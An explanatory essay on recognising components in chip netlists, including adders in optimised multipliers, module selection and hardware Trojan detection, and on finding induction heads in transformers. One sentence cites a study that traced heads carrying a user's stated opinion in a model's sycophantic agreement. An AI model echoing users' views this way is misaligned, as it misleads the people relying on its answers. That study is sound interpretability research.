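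Each stage has variants. Booth encoding handles several bits of one number at a time, which produces fewer partial products. The adders in the second stage can form a plain array or a tree, such as a Wallace or Dadda tree. Chen and colleagues list nine types of final adder.

For two 3-bit numbers and a plain array, the columns look like this:

| Weight | Partial products | Carries coming in | Adders |
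|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a₀b₀ | 0 | none |
| 2 | a₁b₀, a₀b₁ | 0 | 1 half |
| 4 | a₂b₀, a₁b₁, a₀b₂ | 1 | 1 full, 1 half |
| 8 | a₂b₁, a₁b₂ | 2 | 1 full, 1 half |
| 16 | a₂b₂ | 2 | 1 full |

A full adder turns three bits into two, while a half adder leaves the number of bits unchanged. An n-bit multiplier without Booth encoding reduces n² partial products to 2n output bits, so it needs n² − 2n full adders, however they are arranged. A recognition program can be judged against this count, and few other components have such a convenient target. *Implementation of a 8-bit Wallace Tree Multiplier* (2025) describes a design with 38 full adders in the tree and 11 in the final adder. One of these 49 has no incoming carry and could be a half adder, which leaves 48, or 8² − 16. A 128-bit multiplier needs 16,128.

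*Rewriting Environment for Arithmetic Circuit Verification* (Yu, Yasin and colleagues, 2018) uses ABC, an open-source synthesis and verification program, to search for these adders by pairing XOR3 and MAJ3 functions that share all three inputs.

Once an analyst has identified the adders, the operands of a multiplier are easier to separate than those of a plain adder. In the simplest design, the wires entering the adder tree come from two-input ANDs. Each AND combines a bit of one operand with a bit of the other, so the inputs of the ANDs fall into two groups, one for each operand. A sum has the same weight as the bits that went into it and a carry has twice that weight, so the analyst can follow the tree to find the weight of each partial product, then use those weights to work out the order of the bits in each operand. This is harder with Booth encoding, because the partial products are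 no longer simple ANDs.

### What the adders are worth in a proof

Much of the research on finding these adders comes from engineers who want to prove that an optimised multiplier still multiplies. They write each logic function as ordinary arithmetic on 0s and 1s:

XOR3 = a + b + c − 2ab − 2ac − 2bc + 4abc

MAJ3 = ab + ac + bc − 2abc

Doubling the second line and adding it to the first cancels all the products and leaves a + b + c. Yu and colleagues' program starts with the circuit's output written as a number, then replaces each wire with a formula in the wires that feed it until only the circuit's inputs remain. For a correct multiplier, the result is the product of the two operands.

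If the program has not matched a sum with its carry, it has to keep the product terms until they cancel. *Avoiding Big Integers* (Hofstadler, Kaufmann and Chen, 2026) reports that the intermediate formula for a large multiplier can reach millions of terms.

The method can also identify an unknown circuit, since the final formula describes whatever the circuit computes. Yu and colleagues recovered the operations in a 256-bit circuit for A × B + C in 44.7 seconds. The user has to know the order of the output bits, because the starting formula contains their weights.

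Technology mapping makes the proofs much harder. The team mapped the same optimised 64-bit multiplier to three cell libraries:

| Cell library | Types of gate used | Gates with five or more inputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 7 | 0 | 0.1 s |
| 14 nm | 15 | 17 | 35 s |
| 7 nm | 24 | 9,791 | out of memory |

The memory limit was 100 GB. The team had already run several rounds of clean-up on the 14 nm and 7 nm versions, whose libraries most resemble a real chip.

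### How one missing wire hides two adders

Suppose a circuit adds five bits of equal weight, a to e, using two full adders. The first adds a, b and c, and produces a sum s and a carry. The second adds s, d and e. If the second adder begins by computing s ⊕ d, the signal passes through three XOR gates in a row: one for a and b, one for c and one for d. A synthesis program that is trying to make the circuit faster can reduce this to two by rearranging the inputs:

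u = a ⊕ b

v = c ⊕ d

t = u ⊕ v

carry₁ = uc ∨ ¬ub

sum₂ = t ⊕ e

carry₂ = te ∨ ¬td

The outputs are the same as before. The wire t equals s ⊕ d, and both carry formulas write the majority function as a multiplexer. But s itself has disappeared. With at most three wires per cut, these are the matches that matter:

| Output | Cut | Function |
|---|---|---|
| carry₁ | {a, b, c} | MAJ3 |
| t | {a, b, v} | XOR3 |
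| t | {u, c, d} | XOR3 |
| sum₂ | {u, v, e} | XOR3 |
| carry₂ | {t, d, e} | 2:1 multiplexer |

The search finds neither full adder because the only majority function has no XOR3 with the same inputs. The first adder has lost its sum output, and the second has lost an input. Larger cuts do not help. On the cut {a, b, c, d, e}, carry₂ is a five-input function that mixes both adders, and matching it would require a library entry for two adders merged in exactly this way.

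Yin and colleagues wrote a program, BoolE, that tries to recover such adders. They show the same kind of loss in a 3-bit array multiplier, where cut enumeration finds only one of the three full adders after mapping.

Mapping also introduces inversions, so many of the surviving adders match only up to NPN equivalence. These inversions can save transistors. In the 8-bit Wallace multiplier, inverting a full adder's inputs and outputs reduces its estimated size from 42 transistors to 36.

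### Recovering the wire by equality saturation

To find the two adders, a program has to undo the rearrangement without a record of what the synthesis program did. Ordinary rewriting replaces one expression with another, so an unhelpful replacement can rule out a better one later. Equality saturation avoids this by keeping every version. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) divides the procedure into three steps: load the original expressions, apply rewrite rules repeatedly, and extract the best result by some chosen measure.

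An e-graph stores the expressions in groups of equivalents. Each operation takes groups as inputs rather than particular expressions. *SkyEgg* (2025) explains that when a rule matches, the new form joins the old one's group and both remain. Any operation that uses the group can then use either form.

For the five-bit circuit, the program begins with one group for each of the six lines above. A few rules are enough:

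1. The rule x ⊕ (y ⊕ z) → (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z matches t, which is u ⊕ (c ⊕ d). The new form contains u ⊕ c, so the program creates a group for it. This is the missing wire s. The group for t now contains both u ⊕ v and s ⊕ d.
2. The rule (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z → XOR3(x, y, z) adds XOR3(a, b, c) to the group for s. It also adds two forms to sum₂, XOR3(u, v, e) and XOR3(s, d, e).
3. The rule (x ⊕ y)z ∨ ¬(x ⊕ y)y → MAJ3(x, y, z) adds MAJ3(a, b, c) to carry₁ and MAJ3(s, d, e) to carry₂. The second match depends on step 1, because it needs t in the form s ⊕ d.
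4. The program pairs XOR3 and MAJ3 forms that have the same inputs, which gives full adders on {a, b, c} and {s, d, e}.
5. It extracts the version of the circuit with the most full adders, in this case two.

Extraction is difficult because the program has to choose the forms of a component's outputs together. If it chose each one separately, it might write sum₂ as XOR3(u, v, e), which is just as short as XOR3(s, d, e), and it would miss the second adder again. BoolE therefore has its own extraction method for components with several outputs. It also has rules written specifically for Boolean logic.

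On 128-bit array multipliers, which contain 16,128 full adders, Yin and colleagues compared it with ABC:

| Netlist | What counts as a match | Found by ABC | Found by BoolE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped to a factory's cells | NPN full adder | 10,942 | 14,713 |
| After a different optimisation | exact full adder | 0 | 16,001 |

After the second optimisation, ABC found no exact full adders at any width tested. With 128-bit operands, BoolE missed 127, one fewer than the number of bits in each operand, so the misses may come from one row or diagonal of the array. Mapping made the adders harder to recover, and BoolE still missed 1,415 in the mapped circuit.

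Yin and colleagues report that using the recovered adders made verification by computer algebra more than 10,000 times faster in some cases.

The main drawback is that the e-graph can grow quickly. Circuit rewriters commonly include rules for reordering and regrouping inputs, such as those in *E-morphic* (2025), and these rules match almost everywhere. Reordering and regrouping alone give about 17.6 billion ways to write the XOR of ten wires. An e-graph needs only 57,002 operations to represent them all, because the different versions share most of their parts, but that number roughly triples with each extra wire. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* notes that programs often stop at a time limit before they have applied every rule. If an adder is missing from the result, the program may have run out of time before finding it.

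The wire s exists only in the rewritten circuit, so someone analysing the chip can't probe it on the silicon. The second adder also has no gates that belong to it alone, which makes it harder to count how much of the netlist the program has identified.

### Guessing the architecture of the multiplier

ReVEAL, a program by Chen and colleagues, guesses the multiplier's original design without trying to recover every adder. A solver then compares the circuit with a template of that design. The library contains 64 unoptimised templates for each width, which the team could verify in advance because their structure is intact.

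The program examines different parts of the circuit to identify different stages. The eight lowest output bits depend on few inputs and hardly involve the final adder, so the program uses the logic behind them to identify the first two stages. To detect Booth encoding, it checks the region where each wire depends on only two circuit inputs. In the simplest design, this region is shallow because one AND gate forms each partial product. More than two levels of logic there indicate Booth encoding. For the final adder, the program uses the logic near the eight highest output bits. A graph neural network, which computes a description of each gate from those of its neighbours, then classifies the adder tree and the final adder.

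The team trained the network on multipliers from 32 to 60 bits wide and tested it on wider ones. The network identified the tree correctly every time. The correct final adder was among its first three guesses in 98% of cases, so the program tries all three templates in parallel. The program verified 255 of 256 optimised multipliers at 64 and 128 bits. DynPhaseOrderOpt, the best algebraic program in the comparison, verified 191.

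A wrong guess can cost a lot of time. For one 64-bit multiplier with a Brent–Kung final adder, the team timed the solver with several templates:

| Final adder in the template | Time |
|---|---|
| Brent–Kung (correct) | 3.04 s |
| Ripple-carry | 3.37 s |
| Ladner–Fischer | 33.46 s |
| Kogge–Stone | 232.18 s |
| Carry look-ahead | 5,083.42 s |

When they kept the final adder and changed the tree instead, the solver timed out on all three wrong trees.

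The ripple-carry result also shows that the proof doesn't identify the architecture. All 64 templates for a given width compute the same function, so the solver can confirm a match even when the template has the wrong architecture. An analyst who wanted to know which design the engineers used would have to rely on the network's prediction.

ReVEAL also needs a complete multiplier with its output bits in order, since it starts from the lowest and highest bits. On an unlabelled chip, someone would first have to find the multiplier's boundary. A design that combined multiplication with another operation would match no template. Chen and colleagues list multiply-accumulate units, which add each product to a running total, as future work.

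### When a full adder hides a half adder

*Arisca* (Li, Li and Xu, 2026) changes which adders the search keeps. A common extraction program, mockturtle, looks for full adders first. Suppose a full adder contains the wires a ⊕ b and ab, which also feed other parts of the circuit. If mockturtle replaces the whole adder with one block, it has to copy the gates that drive those two wires to supply those other parts. The copies form a half adder, but mockturtle leaves them unlabelled.

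Identifying half adders matters in a proof because the sum and carry of a half adder are never both 1. Any term containing their product is therefore always 0, and a program that has identified the half adder can delete the term at once. Otherwise such terms accumulate and are a major cause of the huge intermediate formulas.

Arisca rejects a full adder if any of its inner wires feeds logic outside it, and looks for half adders there instead. On a standard set of multipliers, this raised the average number of half adders per circuit from 1,022 to 1,125 and reduced the number of full adders from 2,395 to 2,343. The change is small, and the team does not measure its effect on the proofs separately. Arisca also runs several configurations in parallel, which differ in substitution order and other settings, and stops when one succeeds.

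The team tested it on 310 multipliers at 64 bits, first as generated and then after each of two ABC optimisation scripts, resyn3 and dc2:

| Program | As generated | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

AMulet 2.2 has to find the final adder to replace it with a simpler one, so it can verify almost nothing once optimisation has blurred the adder's boundary. Arisca is far more robust, but after dc2 it still fails on 88 of the 310 circuits and does no better than DynPhaseOrderOpt. Li and colleagues explain that optimised circuits are harder because they often contain gates that several parts of the circuit share. If the program expands one path from such a gate and postpones another, the formula accumulates terms that are always 0. They therefore added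 configurations for these circuits that expand several paths at once more readily.

Arisca can also verify circuits other than multipliers. The user enters a formula, and the program proves whether the circuit computes it. The proof took 0.31 seconds for a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds the products. Arisca suits an engineer checking a known design better than an analyst studying an unknown one, because the analyst would have to guess the formula and the order of the wires.

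The rule about inner wires could also mislead an analyst. If unrelated logic, including a Trojan, used a wire inside a full adder, the program would no longer report that adder as one piece.

### Finding the equation without the adders

It is also possible to do without the missing wire. In the rearranged five-bit circuit, the outputs still satisfy

2·carry₁ + 2·carry₂ + sum₂ = a + b + c + d + e

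and s does not appear anywhere in this equation. Hofstadler and colleagues find such equations by sampling. Their program, TalisMan2.0, first collects the full and half adders that are still visible in small cuts. Where there are none, it takes a piece of the circuit, records the values on its wires for many inputs, and solves for coefficients that fit all the records.

Seven records are enough for the example, with all terms on one side of the equation and sum₂ given the coefficient 1. Setting any one input to 1 makes sum₂ equal to 1 and leaves both carries at 0, so each input must have the coefficient −1. Setting a and b to 1 makes only carry₁ equal to 1, so its coefficient is 2. Setting d and e to 1 likewise shows that carry₂ has the coefficient 2. The equation is still a guess, so a SAT solver checks it for all inputs. If the check fails, the counterexample becomes another record and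 the program tries again.

TalisMan2.0 was the only program in the team's test to verify all 207 multipliers, each within five minutes. AMulet2 and Teluma verified all 192 unoptimised multipliers but failed on some of the 15 optimised ones. The team takes this as evidence that rules based on the form of the circuit generalise poorly. But the 15 optimised circuits are a small sample, and all started as the same simple array design with a ripple-carry final adder. None had been mapped to a factory's cells, the step that hurt BoolE most.

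The equations also give an analyst less information than a component would. The equation above shows that a block adds five bits, but it also holds for the original circuit and for any other circuit that adds five bits with these outputs. The program works from a known specification, so it does not have to search a chip for multipliers.

For verification, each equation can have its own proof, which matters because wrong adder matches have led programs to reject correct circuits. *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification* (Kaufmann and Saccomani, 2026) combines the solver's proofs with the algebra in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer checks step by step. This produced one theorem for each of the 192 unoptimised multipliers. Each theorem uses between 62 and 16,997 of the guessed equations, and Lean checks it in under seven minutes.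 A wrongly matched adder would make the proof fail at that adder's equation instead of producing a false verdict on the whole circuit.

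## Resolving overlapping matches and judging the result

The searches for adders, multiplexers, counters and other components run separately, so the same gate can appear in several matches. On the 8051 microcontroller, which has 8,164 gates and 2,748 latches, the program by Subramanyan and colleagues reported 9,392 modules, including 5,447 decoders. An analyst who wants a readable description of the chip has to choose among these modules.

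Memories often cause overlapping matches. A small on-chip memory consists of latches and a circuit that uses an address to select which latch to read. The program looks for trees of gates that start from latches and join into one output, then proves that every address passes the value of exactly one latch to that output. The selection circuit consists of multiplexers, so the multiplexer search also matches those gates.

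In an earlier version of the program, Subramanyan and colleagues deleted any module that lay entirely inside another and left the remaining conflicts to a human. That deletion rule doesn't resolve partial overlaps. Choosing the largest module first is also unreliable, because one module of 50 gates might block two separate modules of 40 gates each.

### Choosing modules with an integer program

The later version solves an integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with linear formulas and whole-number variables. Each module i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the program keeps the module and 0 if it drops it. If Sᵢ is the number of gates in module i, the program has to

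maximise Σᵢ xᵢSᵢ

The variables of all modules that claim the same gate must also add up to at most 1. Each gate then belongs to at most one module, so the sum is the number of gates covered. The analyst can instead set a coverage target and look for the fewest modules that reach it, which should make the description easier to read.

Suppose a 5-bit multiplexer shares slices 4 and 5 with a memory. Each slice has two ANDs and an OR, and all five slices use one inverter on the select wire, so the multiplexer has 16 gates. The memory has 40 gates, including the six shared ones. Let m be 1 if we keep the multiplexer and 0 if we drop it, and define r the same way for the memory. The problem is to maximise 16m + 40r subject to m + r ≤ 1. The best choice is to keep only the memory, which covers 40 gates but leaves the multiplexer's other ten unexplained, even though no other match includes them.

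The multiplexer's slices work independently, so there is no need to drop all of them. The improved formulation gives each slice its own variable, m₁ to m₅, and uses m₀ to record whether any part of the multiplexer remains. The problem is now to maximise

m₀ + 3(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅) + 40r

under these conditions:

- m₄ + r ≤ 1 and m₅ + r ≤ 1, because the memory claims the gates in those two slices.
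- mⱼ ≤ m₀ for every slice j, because no slice works without the shared inverter.
- m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄ + m₅ ≥ 2m₀, so that at least two slices remain if any do.

The best solution keeps the memory and slices 1 to 3, which covers all 50 gates (40 + 9 + 1). This works only if the memory match does not also include the inverter, which would add the condition m₀ + r ≤ 1 and rule out the combination again. The memory search normally leaves such an inverter out because it collects only gates that feed a single other gate.

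The program can also slice decoders, but it has to keep or drop counters and memories whole.

### Coverage on eight designs and a large chip

Subramanyan and colleagues tested the program on eight designs. The table shows coverage, the share of gates in at least one module, first with all overlapping modules kept and then after each method of choosing among them.

| Design | Gates | With overlaps | Whole modules only | With slicing | Modules left, with slicing |
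|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network router | 896 | 65% | 52.5% | 64.3% | 98 |
| Voting machine | 1,360 | 53% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 78 |
| Open8 processor | 1,807 | 70% | 55.2% | 62.3% | 118 |
| 8080 processor | 2,258 | 64% | 52.5% | 60.8% | 181 |
| PIC microcontroller | 3,466 | 69% | 60.8% | 64.7% | 171 |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 94% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 49 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,164 | 79% | 74.6% | 76.0% | 350 |
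| Floating-point unit | 14,291 | 78% | 69.3% | 73.3% | 497 |

Slicing improved coverage on every design, by almost 12 percentage points on the router. It also usually left more modules to read, with 98 instead of 52 on the router. The 8051's 9,392 overlapping modules were reduced to 350.

The three largest designs score highest because much of their logic repeats from bit to bit. In the smaller designs, a larger share of the gates is control logic, which matches little in the library. Size itself is not the cause, since the router is the smallest design and still scores better than three larger ones, including the voting machine, which scores lowest. Memory probably accounts for much of the MIPS processor's 93%, since the processor has 4,380 latches and the final list contains two memories but only one ordinary register.

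On the large system-on-chip, the program covered 68% of the gates that remained after the clean-up, and between 62% and 88% of each of the seven cores. Coverage was highest on the display core, where more than 12,000 of the 19,422 gates belong to the frame-buffer circuit that the team had written a special search for. The general library would have covered much less of that core. For the whole chip, the program reported 4,920 modules and left about 54,000 gates unexplained, so a human would still have many gates to analyze.

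### What coverage leaves out

A gate counts as covered once any module in the final list contains it, even if the module's label is misleading. Most of the program's labels have passed some functional test, so they are rarely plainly false, but the program can still label a three-output comparator a "decoder".

Choosing between overlapping modules can also remove correct labels, because the integer program only counts gates. In this step, the number of counters identified fell from 27 to 0 in the MIPS processor and from 51 to 2 in the floating-point unit. Some of these may have been duplicates or accidental matches, but the program would also drop a real counter if a larger module contained its gates. The coverage figure doesn't distinguish these cases. An analyst interested in counters can check the list from before the selection, or give counters extra weight in the sum.

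To measure how many labels are right, researchers need a design whose structure they already know. Klix and colleagues used six such designs to test DANA, a program that groups flip-flops into registers. They compared its groups with names that the synthesis program had left in the netlist, using purity and normalised mutual information (NMI). Purity is the share of flip-flops that belong to the most common true register in their group. NMI measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a flip-flop's group predicts its true register and vice versa.

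In a circuit with two 4-bit registers, a program that puts all eight flip-flops in one group gets a purity of 0.5 and an NMI of 0. If it instead splits each register into two pairs, purity is 1, even though no group contains a whole register. NMI is lower. Identifying a flip-flop's register takes 1 bit of information, identifying its pair takes 2, and the two share 1 bit, so a common version of NMI gives 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. When the team gave DANA arithmetic blocks and memories they had already identified, purity rose by up to 0.30 and NMI by up to 0.14, though most gains were small.

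Even a known design provides no correct list of multiplexers, because the synthesis program decides which of the designer's conditions become multiplexers.

Small modules are another problem. After the selection, 109 of the 350 modules in the 8051 are rows of gates that combine each bit of a word with one control wire, for example to force the word to 0. Finding such a row explains little until someone works out what drives the control wire. Subramanyan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their modules are small, but point out that there are still at least ten times fewer modules than gates and latches. That reduction supports using the output as a reading aid, but 76% coverage does not mean that someone reading it understands 76% of the design.

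In the iPhone 7 study, Klix and colleagues assigned 83% of the FPGA's gates to some structure, 59% automatically and the rest by hand, but they still could not say what the chip computed. To find out, they built a small adapter between the chip and the phone's circuit board, recorded the real signals, and replayed them in a simulation of the netlist. They then traced the inputs of the chip's four multiply-and-add units back through the multiplexers, one clock tick at a time, which took weeks. This gave them a set of equations, which they turned into a Python script and checked against the recorded outputs.

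The team knew from patents and leaked board plans that the chip controlled the phone's vibration motor, but needed a signal-processing expert to interpret the script. The expert recognised standard filters, a part that estimates the motor's state, and a feedback loop that corrects its movement. The project took months, much of it spent writing tools that did not yet exist.

Checking whether the script reproduces the chip's outputs seems to be a better test of understanding than coverage, because the result is either yes or no. In a second study, on a known signal-processing circuit, the team's improved tools automatically assigned more than 95% of gates. The work took days. An expert who had not been told what the circuit was drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one.

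### Favourable test conditions

Published results may also be better than an analyst should expect on a real chip. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that many methods rely on idealised assumptions, most commonly that the netlist has no errors. Some methods also assume that someone has already divided the netlist correctly into modules, or knows which wire of a module corresponds to which pin of the library component. Others are tested on circuits that contain only arithmetic, or that synthesis has not optimised across module boundaries.

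Methods that rely on proofs are very sensitive to netlist errors. If image analysis connects one bit of a counter to the wrong enable wire, the solver will correctly find that the bits don't match, and the program will reject the whole counter. A looser comparison might still have recognized it. Karadağ and colleagues recommend adding realistic errors to test netlists, which would show how quickly each method's results get worse.

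The reviewers also tried to reproduce published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers in their review came with public tools or data. Two papers shared an artifact, so there were 30 in all, five of which were no longer accessible. All 20 of the available tools ran, though 14 needed repairs first. The reviewers could reproduce key results for just seven artifacts. That is 4% of the 187 papers, but most of the others had published nothing to test, and only 18 had both an available artifact and results that could be checked. Most failures among those 18 came from missing netlists, images or scoring programs, so they do not show that the original results were wrong.

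The tools from the iPhone study are among the seven, although Klix is an author of both papers. The program by Subramanyan and colleagues is not among the 30 artifacts. The large chip isn't public either. Malik notes in *Detecting Hardware Trojans* (2015) that it was a DARPA test case. Other researchers therefore cannot rerun the field's best-known coverage results, and would have to rebuild the program from its description.

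Programs also can't be ranked by their published coverage, because there is no agreed set of test designs and teams count different things. Subramanyan and colleagues count gates in any kind of module, for instance, while Klix and colleagues report a separate figure for arithmetic. Karadağ and colleagues add that most research stops at grouping gates and naming modules. The last step is working out what the recovered algorithm is for, which experts still do by hand.

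### Leads instead of full coverage

Subramanyan and colleagues reply that an analyst looking for a Trojan does not need to identify every gate, because a few recognised components in suspicious places can be enough. Their evidence comes from the two Trojans they planted: the kill switch in the 8051 and the vote-diverting circuit in the voting machine.

| | 8051, clean | 8051, with Trojan | Voting machine, clean | Voting machine, with Trojan |
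|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 8,164 | 8,189 | 1,360 | 1,416 |
| Coverage | 76% | 76% | 45% | 48% |
| Decoders, with overlaps | 5,447 | 5,657 | 41 | 73 |
| Decoders, final list | 48 | 47 | 11 | 12 |
| Counters, final list | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplexers, final list | 141 | 142 | 5 | 7 |

Coverage of the 8051 did not change, but the number of counters rose from five to six. An analyst would not have the clean version to compare with, but could examine six counters one by one. The team describes how the investigation might go:

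1. Find the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic, by following the outputs of the adder and subtractor.
2. Notice a row of gates that can force everything entering the accumulator to 0.
3. Trace the control wire of that row back through several decoders to the extra counter.

The analyst doesn't need to know what the counter counts, because a processor has no obvious reason to permanently erase all its arithmetic results once a count reaches a certain value.

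This example also supports using small, general library entries. An attacker can build a Trojan in many ways, so an entry for one complete Trojan would probably not match a different one, but entries for counters and decoders can match parts of many Trojans.

The decoder counts show why the overlapping matches are worth keeping. In the voting machine, the Trojan added 32 decoders to the full list but only one to the final list. In the 8051, the final list contained one decoder fewer with the Trojan than without it. Subramanyan and colleagues published both lists because the selection can discard modules that would help expose a Trojan.

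The evidence is still weak. The team planted both Trojans itself and argued that an analyst would find them, but it didn't test this by giving the netlists to someone who didn't know where to look. Both Trojans also used components that the library covers well. A Trojan that changed a few transitions in an existing state machine might add no counter, decoder or multiplexer, and could be among the gates that the program leaves unexplained.

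Leads can be enough to find a Trojan or spot a copied design, but they aren't enough to certify that a chip is clean. That requires accounting for every gate, including the 24% of the 8051 and 55% of the voting machine that no module covers.

Other methods can help with the remainder. Malik describes one that simulates the chip and groups wires by how strongly their signals are correlated. A dormant Trojan's signals correlate only weakly with those of the surrounding logic, so its gates tend to form their own group. On eight test circuits, the method flagged between 27% and 100% of the Trojan's gates and wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the others. Even a low error rate produces many false leads on a big design. In an encryption circuit of 164,800 gates and latches, a 2% error rate would produce about 3,300 of them.

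Malik presents this method as a blacklist and library matching as a whitelist, but a library match is not enough to clear a piece of logic. The counter in the kill switch is an ordinary counter that is suspicious because of its connection to the accumulator.

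## Searching a transformer for a known component: the induction head

Much like netlist analysts, researchers looking for induction heads describe the component, list the parts of the network that might be an instance of it, and test each one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, first found induction heads by studying the weights of small transformers with attention layers but no MLPs. Later work turned their description into tests that a program can run on every head of a much larger model.

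### How an induction head works

If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head responds to the next A by raising the score of B as the next token. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token into the current position. The position holding B is then marked as "preceded by A". When A appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies the token there, which is B.

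Take the sequence A B C A B, where the model has to predict what comes next:

| Position | Token | Mark left by the previous-token head | Matches the current token, B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | preceded by A | no |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | **yes** |
| 4 | A | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | B | preceded by A | no |

The induction head attends to position 3 and raises the score of C. The rule works for any A and B because the head does not store which tokens tend to follow which. When the current token has not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and do almost nothing.

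The formula for attention scores shows why one layer is not enough. Write P for the OV matrix of the previous-token head and S for the QK matrix of the induction head. The previous-token head adds P xⱼ₋₁ to the vector at position j, so the induction head's score for position j now includes the term

xᵢᵀ S P xⱼ₋₁

This term compares the current token with the token before position j, whereas a head in the first layer can only compare it with the token at position j itself. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition because the output of one head enters the keys of another.

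The previous-token head has to find the preceding position whatever the tokens are. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, worked out how it does this in a model with 127 million parameters and 144 heads, trained on 100 million words of English. The model's first MLP layer adds a constant vector at every position. The previous-token heads build their queries and keys almost entirely from this constant, so their scores hardly depend on the tokens. The model encodes positions by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key, and each pair rotates at its own speed. With constant queries and keys, the score depends only on the distance Δ between the two positions:

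score(Δ) = Σₚ Aₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ)

Here θₚ is the speed of pair p, Aₚ is its strength and φₚ is a learned phase. The fast pairs make the score peak at Δ = 1. The slow pairs barely change over short distances and subtract about the same amount everywhere, which pushes the score below zero at every position except the preceding one. The strongest previous-token head puts 99% of its attention on the preceding token. This drops to 8% without the fast pairs and to 75% without the slow pairs. The model's induction heads mostly use the slow pairs, which suit their task of matching tokens at any distance.

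### Heads as candidates

A netlist program has to generate its candidates, and the cleaned system-on-chip that Subramanyan and colleagues studied would have had millions of cuts. A transformer's attention layers are divided into heads, so a program can test every head. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads. To find the whole two-head arrangement, a program has to test pairs of heads, but a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has only 9,504 pairs in which one head is in an earlier layer than the other.

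MLP layers offer no such division, although they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An analyst also can't multiply an MLP's two matrices into one, as you can with a head, because there is a nonlinear function between them. Single neurons are the obvious candidates for components, though many respond to several unrelated things. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) explains that a neuron is more likely to mean something on its own than an arbitrary direction in the layer, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

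The constant vector behind the previous-token heads illustrates the difficulty, because no single neuron produces it. Of the 2,688 neurons in the layer, 2,080 contribute in the same direction, and the 132 largest contributors together supply half of the total. A search over single neurons would miss this function, and the layer has far too many groups of neurons to list.

### The test on random tokens

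*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour, because analysing the weights becomes much harder in large models with MLPs. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the score of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens lack the ordinary regularities of language, so a head has almost no way to find the right position except through the repetition.

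Fittschen and colleagues run the prefix-matching test like this:

1. Generate 16 sequences of 128 random tokens and repeat each sequence once.
2. For each token in the repeat, record how much attention the head pays to the token that followed the same token the first time.
3. Average these numbers. A head that scores above 0.3 counts as an induction head.

The team also uses the same text to find previous-token heads, defined as heads that put more than 0.5 of their attention, on average, on the preceding position. The team gives the chance level for these scores as 1/128, or about 0.008, and a model with random weights scores about 0.006 for prefix matching. One of the induction heads in the English-trained model scores 0.70, so it is unlikely to be noise.

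Olsson and colleagues use a slightly different text: a start token followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times. They describe the score using the token before the earlier occurrence, but their definition uses the token after it. To measure copying, they multiply the head's output by the model's final matrix to see which tokens' scores the head raises directly, then compute the share of the increase that goes to the attended token. They rescale the result to run from −1 to 1.

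*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for both prefix matching and copying, and only seven of the 1,024 passed. The paper was about ten other heads, which carry a user's stated opinion, and it used the test to rule out that these were ordinary induction heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences with names in them, and found two heads that attended as induction heads do. It then confirmed the label by running the model on repeated random tokens, which showed that both heads match prefixes and copy.

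This is functional matching, but much less complete than checking every row of a truth table. The induction rule should hold for every pair of tokens A and B. A vocabulary of 16,000 tokens, like the one Fittschen and colleagues use, has 256 million pairs, and their test uses a sample of about 2,000. The score is also an average, so a head that always puts half its attention in the right place gets the same 0.5 as a head that puts all of it there half the time.

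The result also depends on the test input. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested SpiritLM, a model that handles both text and speech, on random text tokens, random speech tokens and a mixture of the two. Mostly the same heads stood out each time, but their scores varied, so a fixed threshold could select different heads for each kind of input.

Whether a head counts as an induction head can depend on the threshold. Olsson and colleagues describe two heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that they consider induction heads. One, which copies text literally, scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying. The other, which also helps to translate between English, French and German, scored 0.85 and 0.20, so a copying threshold of 0.3 would exclude it. The scores also separate heads less sharply in large models than in small ones, which makes any threshold for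 large models more arbitrary.

### Which coordinates matter

An analyst can also examine the weights without running the model on any text. Before comparing heads this way, the analyst has to remove differences in the weights that don't affect what the heads compute, just as Boolean matching ignores the order of a function's inputs.

A head's query and key matrices are not unique. For any invertible matrix R of the right size, you can replace W_Q with R W_Q and W_K with (Rᵀ)⁻¹W_K. The product stays the same:

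(R W_Q)ᵀ (Rᵀ)⁻¹W_K = W_Qᵀ Rᵀ (Rᵀ)⁻¹ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

The same is true of the value and output matrices. The QK and OV products therefore work like a canonical form.

The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. If you rotate every vector in the stream by a matrix O, and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream to match, the model makes the same predictions (leaving normalisation aside). But a QK matrix M becomes O M Oᵀ, which has different entries. There is no reason for two separately trained models to share coordinates, so comparing their QK matrices entry by entry is uninformative. Netlists have a milder version of this problem, because a function's input wires can be ordered in only finitely many ways, while a stream can be rotated in infinitely many.

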